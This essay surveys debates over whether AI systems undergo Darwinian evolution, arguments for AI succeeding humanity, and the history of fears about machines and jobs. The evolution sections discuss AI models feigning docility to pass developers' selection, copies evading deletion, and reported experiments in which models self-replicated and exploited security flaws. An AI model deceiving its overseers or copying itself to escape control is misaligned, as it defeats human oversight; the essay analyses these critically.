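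Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many pups they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed dogs that attacked humans or stopped those dogs from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI models easily meet the definition, because companies decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that being domesticated doesn't make an animal or an AI system safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

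They also deny that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. But a plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. Users may not notice when an AI system misleads them, so its maker may never lose customers over it.

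Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. On the second point, they reply that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics, and that new potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. The potato example is an odd reassurance, because Hendrycks is worried about this kind of harmful surprise. An AI system, unlike a potato, might also learn which tests its developers use.

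An AI system might learn to act docile just to pass its developers' selection. Boudry and Friederich find this objection close to circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to want to deceive its developers. But every Darwinian argument starts with a variant that arose for some other reason. Training could produce a slight tendency to mislead, which selection would then only have to spread. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that this tendency would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They don't rule out that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way, but they wouldn't call that natural selection.

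### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, uses a similar distinction to reach a more worrying conclusion. Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, both Hungarian biologists, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises from an open environment without human control. They call AI evolvable if Darwinian evolution can act on its components, its ways of learning or the conditions of its use. They think such AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence, much as a virus can be dangerous without any intelligence.

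One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no one specifying which programs should win. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, credits it as the first work to show that programs could evolve in complex ways. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his long answer to the three researchers, that Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. So code can evolve selfishness without anyone designing it. But Tierra's programs lived in a sealed simulation, so their success there is weak evidence of how AI agents would fare on the internet.

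The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, is closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and has a language model write a new version, which it then tests. Versions that do well can become parents themselves. Since the agents write code, getting better at the tests also makes the system better at improving itself. Müller and colleagues see techniques like this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people selected the programming exercises and software bugs used as tests. He quotes Anthropic's model Claude, which, in a discussion with him about the paper, compared the machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

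His reply has been weaker since July 2026. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the test evolves along with the agents and gets harder as they improve. Alex Iacob, its lead author, says that a test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". If that is right, researchers who let the test evolve have given up some of their power to decide what counts as better, though they still run the machine and control reproduction.

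Müller and colleagues also draw a comparison with antibiotics. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. They argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will likewise favour whatever escapes it, unless the control is 100% effective. Suppose one in a thousand copies of variant A can avoid deletion, and these copies grow by 10% each cycle while the rest shrink by 1%. A's total numbers fall for the first 44 cycles, so deletion seems to be working. After about 66 cycles, most of A's copies can't be deleted.

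### The argument in 2026

Boudry published a shortened version of his essay as a letter in the same journal. He accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks that some AI systems will probably "go feral" one day, by accident or through malice. But he denies that current research is bringing that day close, or that it would be the end of the world.

Much of the disagreement is about whether dogs are a good model for AI. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't affect who is in charge. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have outplayed every grandmaster for years without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it, so it is weak evidence that people could control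 an agent that can read its instructions, write code and use the internet.

They also argue that nobody is really in charge of open-weight models. Even if a company selects for obedience, later users may select for content that spreads fast or gets past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, like the countless farmers who shaped medieval crops. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. That seems right in general, but spammers, fraudsters and propagandists all want content that gets past filters, and a system bred to produce it is by definition harder to control.

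Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry's letter in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Arithmetic supports their point about rare failures. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would escape 100,000 random tests about nine times in ten. If the system then handled ten million tasks a day, the fault would appear about ten times daily.

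They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models used security flaws to break into computers and copy themselves there. They say that evolution didn't produce this ability, but that the ability would allow an ecosystem to begin. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulation now, and they invoke the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm.

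Boudry responds in another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. His examples include nuclear power, whose opponents, he argues, kept more polluting fuels in use. He allows that a special rule for catastrophes might be reasonable, which concedes most of what the three researchers need for their argument. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether its deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's chances of being copied because laboratories retrain models that show it. If so, a model that deceives without getting caught has a better chance of being copied than one that is caught.

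Boudry argues that feral AI would be bearable because the long arms race between computer viruses and security software hasn't caused a catastrophe. But he and Friederich had classed most viruses as copiers that don't vary, and Schmidgall says viruses can't evolve. Some do rewrite their own code to avoid detection, as Boudry notes, but the record mostly concerns programs that people had to improve by hand. Boudry also compares feral AI to parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts. That comparison holds only as long as AI needs people to run its power stations and make its chips.

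For Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful, but regulators can't enforce it until someone turns it into measurements. They propose checking an AI deployment for five properties:

- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its memories, instructions or code persist from one version to the next;
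- what can change them;
- what rewards some versions over others;
- what access it has to the outside world, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry, and no agent could rent computing power or deploy itself without approval. Despite the title, these thresholds are mostly prohibitions and don't include a number. The copying example suggests that regulators could use the number of further copies each copy makes without human approval, since an outbreak dies out by itself when that number is below one.

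### Could humans and AI merge?

Szathmáry warns in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that AI may replace or at least dominate humans in a new "major transition" in evolution if people lose control of its reproduction. He helped to develop the idea of major transitions with the British biologist John Maynard Smith. In the transitions that interest Rainey, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to bodies, and two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cells that make up plants and animals.

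In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) thinks that something similar could happen to humans and AI. He imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents onto devices for their children. Each person and device would form a pair. The pairs would differ from one another and produce pairs like themselves, so natural selection would act on person and device together. The devices would not need to reproduce by themselves, because the law would make people copy them. Rainey calls this kind of outside arrangement a scaffold. He expects people and devices to become so dependent on each other that the scaffold would eventually be unnecessary.

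He supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in colour, one red and one green. The experimenters put a mixture into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked the wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an even mix, which looked yellow, the mixture survived. Green corresponds to variant A. It grew faster inside each well, but the experimenters could override that advantage by choosing which wells reproduced.

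Families would be a poor substitute for wells. If a human generation lasts 25 years, an advantage as large as A's would take about 2,500 years to prevail, and nobody would be using the same kind of device by then. Software companies also update everyone's devices at once, which would erase the inherited differences that selection needs. Rainey himself notes a similar problem with the microbes in the human body, which would evolve as a unit with their hosts only if babies got them from their mothers and nowhere else.

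In 2026 Rainey suggested a faster route through companies, which compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and create a similar company. Competition would favour the combinations of company and AI that reproduced most reliably, and these would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI's decisions. Franchises already do something like this with manuals, so AI might only speed up an old process. Still, this is the most plausible of Rainey's scenarios, and it does not depend on children, laws or runaway agents.

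The merger is gentler than Szathmáry's takeover only because humans survive it. One of the microbes that merged long ago became the cell's nucleus, which controls the rest, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up as the mitochondria, even though they made the AI. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, call the question speculative. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also asks what it would take for a human and an AI to count as one mind, since evolving as a unit might not be enough.

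### What would settle the dispute?

None of these writers denies that software can evolve. Even Boudry, who is among the least worried, supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. The writers disagree about how close such agents are to evolving in the wild and about what commercial competition does to AI in the meantime.

Natural selection would apply to an AI agent copying itself across the internet only if the copies differed, passed on their differences and became more common because of them. Investigators could check this as virologists do, by collecting samples over time and working out which descended from which. If later copies were better at avoiding deletion, and no person had made the changes, an ecosystem scenario would have begun. If the copies were all identical, or if people had written every improvement, the agent would be a familiar kind of malware.

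Commercial AI needs a different test. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is making models better at doing what people intend, and that newer models score higher on tests of this. But a model that was better at hiding its faults would also score higher. Comparing equally capable models on tests their developers had never seen would provide stronger evidence. If the models that spread fastest did worse on those tests than their less popular rivals, Hendrycks would have the evidence he lacks. If they did as well or better, domestication would be the better description. To support Rainey's idea about companies, business records would have to show that firms founded on a copied AI system resemble their parent firm more than they resemble their competitors.

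## Who wants AI to succeed humanity, and what do critics answer?

Some people hope that AI will take humanity's place. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* made this hope respectable in 1988, but a later quarrel between two billionaires did more to publicize it.

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The wording is from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, and Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats it from a *Wall Street Journal* essay about "cheerful apocalyptics". Musk repeated his account in a December 2026 interview with the American magazine *Tablet*, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He says he insisted that the future must contain humans and not only machine minds, that Page called him a speciesist, and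 that he asked which team Page was on. Neither account is Page's own, and Musk now has a rival AI business, so Page's exact position is uncertain.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on systems that learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars, planets and life, and that people should be proud to be starting the next stage, in which intelligent beings are designed. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and would regard some of them, though not self-driving cars, more as citizens than as tools. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he estimates that superintelligent agents are several decades away.

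Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". The founders argue from thermodynamics that living things capture energy and give it off as heat, and that more intelligent civilisations do this on a larger scale. They want people to help this process along and profess no particular loyalty to biology as the carrier of intelligence, so their view allows AI to succeed humanity but does not require it. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but also wrote there that people will always be the masters of technology. Many people who use the e/acc label seem to want only faster technology and fewer rules.

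Daniel Faggella, an American AI entrepreneur, goes further than any of them. He wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. Landymore quotes him as saying that opposable thumbs will not be "the eternal locus of all moral value and volition". Faggella asks that a successor be conscious and keep developing new powers. In a conversation for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he and the writer Robert Wright also discussed successions to avoid.

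Faggella held a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. People who attend such events don't necessarily agree with him. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

### Musk's bootloader

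A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Ginevra Davis, *The Silicon Man*, Arena Magazine). He added that this role was unfortunately more and more probable (Alvy, *Superinteligencias futuras*, Spanish blog post, 2015). On 5 October 2026 he used the same image without the regret, writing that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

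Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects alarmed reactions to Musk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that the mask had come off. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. Nica Marie Virtudazo gives a milder reading in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader...* (IBTimes UK, 2026), writing that Musk had recast an old warning but was still concerned about safety.

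Musk's later interviews mostly support the milder reading. Two weeks after the post, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people can't expect to keep control of minds vastly more intelligent than their own, and that he hoped an AI with enough curiosity would find humanity worth keeping. He compared the likely relationship to that between people and chimpanzees in a nature reserve. The conversation also appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In the *Tablet* interview, he rejected the idea that humans should give way to digital minds, because nobody knows how robust those minds will be. He prefers the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people.

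So Musk appears to expect AI to take charge, and to want humans to survive when it does. On this evidence, his critics are wrong to say that he wants people gone. They still have reason to object, because humans living under AI control would not decide the limits placed on them.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on the world, because people don't agree about how to run it.
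2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

If each of the four steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which is high but not inevitable. Sutton could answer that he set no deadline, and that the second and third steps become more likely the longer researchers keep working.

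Time doesn't help the first step in the same way. Countries with no common plan for the world have agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to outlaw biological weapons. Bans can fail, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on biological weapons, but countries only have to agree on one thing to make a ban, without a world government or a shared philosophy.

The fourth step is true between humans and other animals, but much less true among humans. Physicists built the atomic bomb, for example, but politicians decided where to drop it. An AI system's power would depend on its goals and on who could stop it, as well as on its intelligence. Sutton's conclusion also covers both machines replacing humans and humans being enhanced. Parents who would be horrified to see machines replace their grandchildren might not mind if their grandchildren had better memories.

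David Shapiro, a writer on AI, used to believe in replacement and now argues against it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) accepts that machines will surpass people in practically every ability that matters. He argues that they still won't replace people, because everyone wants to go on living and so nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. But for replacement to happen, investors need only pay for one labour-saving system after another, as Samuel Butler's prophet predicted. Shapiro considers this gradual route and says he isn't convinced, since people might just as easily use superintelligence to perfect the human body as to leave it behind.

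In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) proposed viewing AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. This conclusion needs another premise, because even a sound proof that something is inevitable would not settle how to feel about it. People go to great lengths to postpone death, for example, although it is also inevitable.

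Sutton was more careful when speaking with Patel. He acknowledged that succession could turn out badly, and said that people who think the world is in a poor state, as he does, will be more open to change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind succession would be before supporting it.

### From evolution to ethics

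Page's phrase "natural and desirable" is short for a separate argument: evolution replaces simpler beings with more capable ones, and AI will be more capable than humans, so humans ought to make way.

In Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), the biologist PZ Myers complains that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". The phrase "next step in evolution" deserves the complaint, because it suggests that evolution progresses towards higher forms. Natural selection sometimes favours a larger brain, but it often favours a simpler body, as in parasites that have lost organs they no longer need, and bacteria still vastly outnumber animals with brains.

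Even if evolution led toward higher forms of life, nobody would be obliged to advance it. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally, argued in an 1893 lecture, "Evolution and Ethics", that society makes moral progress by fighting the cosmic process rather than imitating it. Medicine, for example, saves people whom natural selection would have removed. The e/acc appeal to thermodynamics also fails to show that people should advance the process it describes. The laws of physics hold whatever people do, and turning energy into heat is not an achievement in itself, since a forest fire does it too.

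Sutton's version is odder, because he doesn't think AI successors would evolve in Darwin's sense. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems will design other AI systems and may never replicate. The biologist's objection therefore doesn't apply to him, but he also can't cite natural selection in support of his view. His claim that people understand designed minds fits a future science better than present AI, whose developers can't fully explain what their systems have learned.

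### Do greater minds deserve the future?

Faggella's case doesn't depend on inevitability. Put as premises and a conclusion, the general argument is this:

1. A being's moral worth depends on qualities of its mind, such as its intelligence, its range of experience or its potential.
2. AI could have far more of these qualities than people do.
3. The beings with the greatest moral worth should control the future.
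4. So AI should control the future, and humanity should make way for it.

The first premise combines several qualities, and the argument depends on which of them makes a being more valuable. If intelligence alone does, a brilliant adult is worth more than a slow one, which hardly anyone accepts. If experience does, the successor has to be conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. If people handed the world to unfeeling machines like George Eliot's, everything of value might disappear and nobody would be left to notice. Faggella's requirement that the successor be conscious answers this objection in principle, but people would have to make an irreversible decision without knowing whether the successor met it.

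The third premise is even weaker. Shapiro calls the step from "superior" to "therefore must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". He points out that humans, whom successionists consider morally inferior, protect many species less capable than themselves. A superior being that wouldn't do as much for humans would be less impressive than successionists claim. Besides, if AI minds had great worth, that would at most be a reason to create some. It would be a reason to remove people only if the two couldn't share the available resources.

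A successionist can reply that resources are finite, so any matter that sustains a human could sustain something better. The American philosopher Robert Nozick anticipated this argument in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more happiness than anyone else from what it consumes that sacrificing everyone else to it would maximize total happiness. Nozick meant this as an objection to any theory on which only total happiness matters, but successionists who argue from totals have to endorse the sacrifice.

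### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

When Page called Musk a speciesist, he used a word from the animal rights movement. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that ignoring a being's suffering because of its species is a prejudice like racism. Page's use of the word implies that preferring humans to AI is the same mistake.

Singer's principle is that similar interests deserve similar consideration. It applies to AI only if AI has interests, which again depends on consciousness. If it has interests, the principle gives it a claim to decent treatment, and Sutton's worry about enslaving it becomes serious. But humans keep their claims too, because the principle also forbids disregarding them on the basis of their species.

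Sutton suggests that people set aside being human and take "the point of view of the universe". The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that the universe has a point of view. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he argued that human lives matter to humans and don't need cosmic importance to do so. He imagined wise, benevolent aliens who could run the Earth better than people do, and thought the only question left for a person who supported them was which side that person was on. Musk asked Page much the same question.

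Appealing to this kind of loyalty is dangerous because racists appeal to loyalty too. Loyalty can justify favoring one's own kind, but it doesn't excuse cruelty to others. Parents may spend their savings on their own child but may not rob the child next door. By the same standard, people may want humanity to continue, and do much to secure that, without having to show that humans are the best thing in the universe, but they may not torment conscious machines for their own convenience.

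Sutton argues instead that AI systems could count as "our offspring" if people chose to see them that way. He asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether anyone would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Patel objected that kinship is a weak reason to trust a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody should be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. Patel would teach AI systems honesty and integrity, as parents teach children. The comparison with parents also flatters AI companies, which make AI systems by the million and rent them out.

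Critics also object that if one group releases a successor the rest of humanity can't refuse, that group decides the future for everybody without the others' consent. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion people live on Earth and about 8.3 billion of them don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumanity to take over. The second figure is rhetoric rather than a count, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

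Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called it somewhat aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way. That is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that people can't agree about how to run the world. If they can't, they won't all agree to hand it over, and a succession that happened anyway would be imposed on those who refused. He also observed that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, which is true, but people usually raise it as a complaint.

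### What the label leaves out

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the word "successionism" leaves out too many people who deserve the same criticism. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates two groups. AI successionists want to build autonomous machines that displace humanity like an invasive species on an island. A larger group rejects that but wants transformed humans, enhanced or copied into computers, to replace present ones. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Earlier, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres had distinguished people who want a posthuman replacement from the pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to die out without one.

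Torres cites Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of people the label hides. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and he has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later copying. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out.

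The distinction is useful, and it explains why Sutton's phrase "augmented humans" deserves more attention than it gets. But the accusation also relies on a prediction. Torres recognises a "coexistence view", whose holders want posthumans to live alongside ordinary people, but considers it implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who consumed their resources. That may be right, but it doesn't show what Altman or Amodei wants, since someone can wrongly expect coexistence without favouring extinction. Torres also puts Eliezer Yudkowsky in the pro-extinctionist camp, although he campaigns to stop superintelligence. Because the category includes both him and Page, it is a poor guide to what its members would do in the near term.

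### How many successionists are there?

Nobody has published a count of the people who want AI to succeed humanity. Only a handful of people have defended succession at length under their own names, and some of them, like Sutton, attach conditions. Musk's post had 5.61 million views and about 20,000 likes when Torres reproduced it, but people also view posts they hate, and liking a remark about the stars doesn't mean wanting humanity to go extinct. Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority would go along with Faggella.

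Claims about influence are bolder. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that the believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, so his testimony is worth something, but Landymore reports no names from him and no decision that one of the believers changed. According to Landymore's headline, leading figures "secretly" hope for humanity's end, but his main example, Sutton, states his views in public lectures and, as Landymore admits, doesn't run a big technology company.

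In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) explains why the belief might spread among people who build AI. People working on a technology that might be catastrophic feel a conflict, and look for a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism offers such a story, though Kulveit calls it a less common solution than telling oneself that the risk is low or that the good guys should build the technology first. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether successionists are right. A hostile observer could just as easily attribute the fear of AI to the pleasure of knowing a terrible secret.

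Page is the most likely example of a believer with real power, since he ran Google while it was recruiting the strongest AI researchers in the world. But Google had ordinary commercial reasons to do so. The clearest effect anyone has attributed to Page's view was on an opponent, Musk, who says their quarrel at the party was the last straw that led him to found OpenAI.

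## How did machines come to be seen as a threat to work?

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers calling themselves followers of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice, broke into workshops and smashed machines. Many of these machines were stocking frames, which Nottinghamshire knitters had used for about two centuries. The knitters mostly attacked the frames of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or sold shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire the grievance was closer to the modern fear of losing work to machines. Croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked new machines that did the same job with fewer people.

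Parliament made frame-breaking, the smashing of textile machines, a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The economist Andrea Maneschi notes that the public marvelled at the new machinery, but much of the working class saw it as a threat to their livelihood. Most economists thought the workers were mistaken, but David Ricardo, one of the most eminent, later decided that they had a point.

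### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He set out his reasoning in a chapter called "On Machinery", which he added to his main book in 1821. Suppose new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many. Half the workers must leave the trade. But the money that paid them still exists, and its owners will want to use it to make something else. Since people's desire for comforts has no clear limit, Ricardo had expected the workers to find new jobs at the old wages and enjoy cheaper stockings.

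By 1821, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo thought this was wrong, because the money to pay wages might no longer be available. He imagines a capitalist who produces food and other necessities and has £13,000 a year to spend on workers. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine.

| | Before | While half the workers build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
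| Money for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Value of necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 of the wealth is now a machine. After taking the usual profit, the capitalist can pay only about 42% of the old wage bill. Profits can therefore hold steady or grow while the output that supports workers shrinks. Ricardo had earlier missed this because he assumed that a country's total output must rise when the income of capitalists and landlords rises. He concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

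Ricardo admitted that his example depends on a sudden change. In practice, he wrote, inventions come gradually, and capitalists mostly pay for machines out of new savings instead of the existing wage fund. Cheaper goods also let them save more and eventually hire more. He opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. His follower John McCulloch did not accept even the example, and argued in an 1830 textbook that better machinery usually increases the demand for labour.

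Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the cotton industry changed Ricardo's mind. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving, which people still did at home on handlooms. The number of factory spinners and handloom weavers grew from 168,000 in 1788 to 274,000 in 1806. That count overstates the gain because it leaves out the people who had spun by hand at home, but an economist who had seen this growth had some reason to be optimistic.

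Weavers' average weekly wage then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, which Acemoglu and Johnson connect with the arrival of the power loom. Their own figures suggest that the loom was only part of the cause. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when it still had 240,000 handloom weavers, many more than in 1806. Too many people had crowded into a trade that was easy to learn. Power looms did their worst damage later, when there were far more of them and one boy with two looms could do the work of up to fifteen cottage weavers. Ricardo's chapter doesn't mention the weavers, though it is reasonable to guess that they influenced him.

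### How machines destroy and create jobs

Economists now distinguish three effects that Ricardo was trying to separate. The displacement effect is the work people lose when a machine takes over their tasks. The productivity effect is the work they gain when production becomes cheaper and customers buy more of the product, or spend what they save on other things that people must supply. The new-task effect is work that nobody did before, such as repairing the machines or designing products the machines make possible.

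Take a firm with 100 workers that installs a machine. Each unit now needs 40% less labour, and the price falls by 20%. What happens to employment depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand. If that elasticity is a constant *e*, then

workers needed = 100 × 0.6 × 0.8^(−*e*)

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 12% and the firm needs about 67 workers. With the same machine but customers who respond more to price, at an elasticity of 3, sales nearly double and the firm needs about 117. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 2.3.

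In the first case customers also spend about 11% less on the product in total, which leaves them money for other goods and creates jobs elsewhere. If the machine creates work for 20 technicians and designers too, the firm employs 87 people. Some of the 33 who lost their old jobs might get the new ones, but a weaver needs time to retrain as a technician, and the jobs may be in another town.

Even when demand for labour rises, pay may not. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, point out that early factory workers had no legal right to bargain together and that fewer than one man in ten could vote. They find that British wages as a whole were roughly flat until at least the 1820s. A weaver who lost a good living in 1815 could have reached the end of their working life before pay recovered.

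### Keynes and technological unemployment

The fear got its modern name during the next great slump. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes told readers they would soon hear much about a new disease, "technological unemployment". He defined it as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Because the definition depends on relative speed, such unemployment can be severe even if new work always appears in the end.

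Keynes thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He worried more about what they would do with their free time. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought the idle rich of his day were a discouraging example.

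British income per head has since risen more than fourfold, so the first prediction was largely right, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky observes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity. Keynes had written about average income, which can rise eightfold while many people still need a full week's wages to pay the rent. His essay doesn't explain how someone who works three hours a day would get a share of what the machines produce.

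### The automation debate of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, activists and scholars that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, made that problem central to its case. On 22 March 1964 the committee sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals, in weapons, human rights and production. It called the third "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. A White House lawyer replied soon afterwards.

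The committee argued that most people get the right to consume by holding a job. When machines take the jobs, people without wages stop buying, factories that could supply everyone stand partly idle, and more workers lose their wages. As evidence, it noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than before, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or above. It put unemployment among black teenagers at about 30%. It also estimated that 8 million people wanted work but had none, twice the official figure, because many had given up looking.

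The committee wanted the government to encourage automation and guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. It thus combined the economic-burden story with the human-growth story, arguing that machines impoverished people under the existing rules but would free them under better ones. For the transition, most members also wanted public works, cheap housing and 100,000 extra teachers trained each year. Two members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that such job programmes suited the old economy, since machines would also fill the new conventional jobs.

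Similar worries had already reached Washington. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), John F. Kennedy's government had planned to retrain several hundred thousand workers. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. In August 1964 Congress set up a commission of business leaders, union leaders and academics. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

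*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, agrees that productivity was growing faster, by 3.2% a year since 1947 compared with 2% before. But it attributes the high unemployment to weak demand, arguing that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission reasoned that if the labour force grows by 1.5% a year, output per hour grows by 2.8%, and average hours shrink by 0.3%, total output must grow by about 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 American output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

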